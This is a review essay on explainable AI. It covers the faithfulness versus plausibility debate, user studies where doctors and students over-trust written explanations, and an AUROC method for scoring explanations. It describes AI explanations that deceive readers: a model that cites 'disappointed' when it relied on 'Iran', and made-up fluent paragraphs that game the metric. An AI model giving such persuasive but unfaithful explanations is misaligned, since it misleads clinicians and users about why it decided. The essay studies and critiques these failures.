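In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to pursuing plausibility on ethical grounds. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A designer who rewards plausibility makes persuasion the system's goal. They liken the difference this makes when the model is wrong to that between "an innocent mistake and an intentional lie".

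They illustrate this with an imaginary two-part system. The first part selects words from a film review, and the second predicts from those words alone whether the review is positive or negative. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. In the training data, "Iran" occurs mostly in negative reviews. The first part arrives at "negative" because of that word, but it has learned to select "disappointed" instead, because human annotators rarely gave reasons like "Iran". The second part then predicts "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction, but anyone who reads the explanation will think that the model made too much of a small complaint.

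The explanation can be deceptive even if the model intends nothing, because people trained the model to give reasons that look human. But it is deceptive because it is unfaithful. If the model had really relied on the word "disappointed", the same explanation would have been both plausible and honest.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that users do not seek to be persuaded that a decision is correct "even when it is", so the objection applies to rewarding convincing explanations of right answers as well as wrong ones. They would make explanations faithful and let users decide whether the model's reasons were good.

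Plausibility still has supporters in medicine. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four tests for explanations from AI medical devices. The tests check, in order, whether a method gives similar explanations for similar images, whether its explanations are plausible, whether they are faithful, and whether they help clinicians with their task. Methods that do badly on the first three need not go on to expensive studies with clinicians.

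Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and score badly on plausibility. Because the framework tests plausibility before faithfulness, evaluators could reject the method for revealing the flaw, though they would not have to, since the framework sets no pass marks. But only the studies with clinicians could show whether a method makes wrong predictions more convincing.

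### How explanations affect the people who read them

For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest X-rays each. For every image, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was present. They saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told participants that each of the four formats came from a different AI system, but the same classifier made all the suggestions, 70% of which were right.

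Radiologists had rated the factual correctness of each explanation, so the researchers could separate the effect of a wrong suggestion from that of a wrong explanation. They also chose cases so that every level of correctness was well represented. Factually correct explanations of wrong suggestions would be less common in ordinary use, because wrong suggestions generally came with much less accurate explanations.

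Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when they had a written explanation alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. When the system's suggestion was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. If the written explanation of a wrong suggestion was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than if they had no explanation.

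The same readiness to agree helped when the suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, with accuracy 6.6 points higher for written explanations than for heatmaps. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in a study where 30% of suggestions were wrong. With a more accurate system, greater agreement would probably do more good than harm on average, though it would still make the remaining errors harder to catch.

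Participants were not good judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the written ones the most useful and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

The results support the idea that explanations should be good when the prediction is right and poor when it is wrong. When explanations fit this pattern, participants who saw both a heatmap and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When a right prediction had a poor explanation or a wrong prediction had a good one, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. However, the researchers sorted the cases afterwards, using the radiologists' verdicts. The study does not show how a system could give poor explanations of its wrong predictions without knowing which ones were wrong.

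A bad explanation can also put people off a right answer. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, call this the XAI halo effect. They contrast it with the white-box paradox, in which a good explanation persuades people to accept bad advice. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, but 6 of those answers came with an explanation that did not fit the puzzle. In one puzzle, it correctly chose "flowers" as the odd one out in a list of words, but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

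Students did significantly worse when a right answer came with a bad explanation, even though those puzzles were easier. A randomly chosen accuracy score from the condition with good explanations would be higher than one from the condition with bad explanations about 79% of the time. Bad explanations hurt weaker students more than stronger ones.

The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that the students did not notice the bad explanations. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the halo effect, because students who noticed nothing wrong would have had no reason to reject the answer. With only 22 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect a real difference in confidence.

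*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and Hong and Roth's study both suggest that language models' explanations can also make people more likely to accept answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The first study found that people accepted both right and wrong answers more often, which is the pattern assumed in the 0.5% calculation.

### Measuring plausibility as a signal of correctness

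*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts one use of plausibility, which is to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It supports this with a simple model of a doctor who either accepts a prediction or rejects it and decides alone. Let *m* be the AI model's accuracy and *h* the doctor's. If the doctor accepts a share *a* of the predictions regardless of whether they are right, then:

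joint accuracy = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Joint accuracy is a weighted average of *m* and *h*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With *m* = 0.90, *h* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.70, it is 0.87, and the AI model would do better alone.

Now suppose the explanations lead the doctor to accept 95% of right predictions but only 50% of wrong ones. Of all cases, 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% are right predictions that the doctor accepts and 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% are wrong ones that the doctor accepts. The doctor decides the remaining 9.5% alone and gets 80% of them right:

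joint accuracy = 0.855 + 0.095 × 0.80 = 0.931

Together, they do better than either would alone.

The calculation assumes that doctors are no more accurate on the cases where they reject the prediction than on the others. If they reject predictions mainly when they know a case well, joint accuracy could exceed 0.90 even if plausibility were unrelated to the AI model's errors. Signalling correctness is therefore only one way explanations could improve decisions.

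AUROC can measure how well plausibility signals correctness. Here it is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the more plausible explanation. Ties count as half. The table shows invented plausibility scores for two explanation methods on the same six predictions.

| Prediction | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.9 |
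| Right | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Pairing each of the three right predictions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. For method A, the wrong prediction with a score of 0.8 scores lower than one right prediction, the same as another and higher than the third, which gives 1.5 points. The other two wrong predictions score lower than all three right ones, which gives 6 points.

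AUROC for A = 7.5 / 9 ≈ 0.83

For method B, two wrong predictions each tie with all three right ones, which gives 3 points. The remaining wrong prediction loses to all three, which gives another 3.

AUROC for B = 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Filtered | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Scaled | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Unfiltered, filtered and scaled scoring all rank method B above method A because B's explanations are more convincing. AUROC ranks A higher because its explanations better help a reader judge which predictions to trust. Stratified scoring would also show the problem with B, whose explanations average 0.90 for right predictions and 0.80 for wrong ones, compared with 0.80 and 0.43 for A.

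The result depends heavily on who rates the explanations. The e-ViL benchmark discards ratings from people who get the question wrong, but that rule would not work here because those are the people an explanation could mislead. Raters who already know that an answer is wrong may mark its explanation down, which would raise the AUROC even if the explanation gave no warning. Researchers would therefore need raters who resemble the intended users, and would have to check how well those raters judge the predictions without an explanation. Raters may also disagree about what is plausible. When Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons to rate heatmaps, the surgeons' agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

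AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model is right, so researchers would have to report accuracy separately. A very accurate model makes so few errors that a single misleading explanation could change the AUROC considerably.

### Reasonable mistakes and borrowed confidence

Some mistakes are reasonable. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy area that could be either pneumonia or fluid. A model relies on this area and predicts pneumonia, but the patient has fluid. The explanation "there is a cloudy area in the lower left lung" is true, plausible and faithful, but it would lower the AUROC because the prediction is wrong, while a vague or irrelevant explanation would raise it. Maximising the AUROC could therefore make explanations less faithful.

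Right answers reached for poor reasons create the same incentive. When the classifier recognises a bee by the flower, a faithful heatmap looks implausible and lowers the AUROC, whereas one that falsely highlighted the insect would raise it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* says that any explanation method should first pass a faithfulness test. That would remove the incentive if researchers had a reliable test, but existing tests often give conflicting results.

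A method could also get a high AUROC by making its explanations more plausible when the model is more confident. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for three right predictions, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 for three wrong ones. A program could write a fluent, detailed paragraph whenever confidence was above 0.80 and a muddled one otherwise. Readers would find every explanation of a right prediction more plausible than any explanation of a wrong one, so the AUROC would be 1. But the paragraphs could be entirely made up, and readers would learn nothing from them that they couldn't learn from the confidence figure. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would probably score 1 as well.

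Researchers can check for this by calculating the AUROC of the confidence figures, which is also 1 in this example, and then comparing predictions with similar confidence. If plausibility still separates right predictions from wrong ones, the explanations contain information that the confidence figures don't. This matters most for confident errors, such as the misclassified texts in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study. The model's confidence in those texts was always above 90%, and the program would have written a fluent paragraph for each one.

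Cabitza and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation whenever the model's confidence is below a high threshold. This would keep readers from mistaking a muddled, low-confidence explanation for the model's reasons. But they would still see explanations for wrong predictions made with high confidence.
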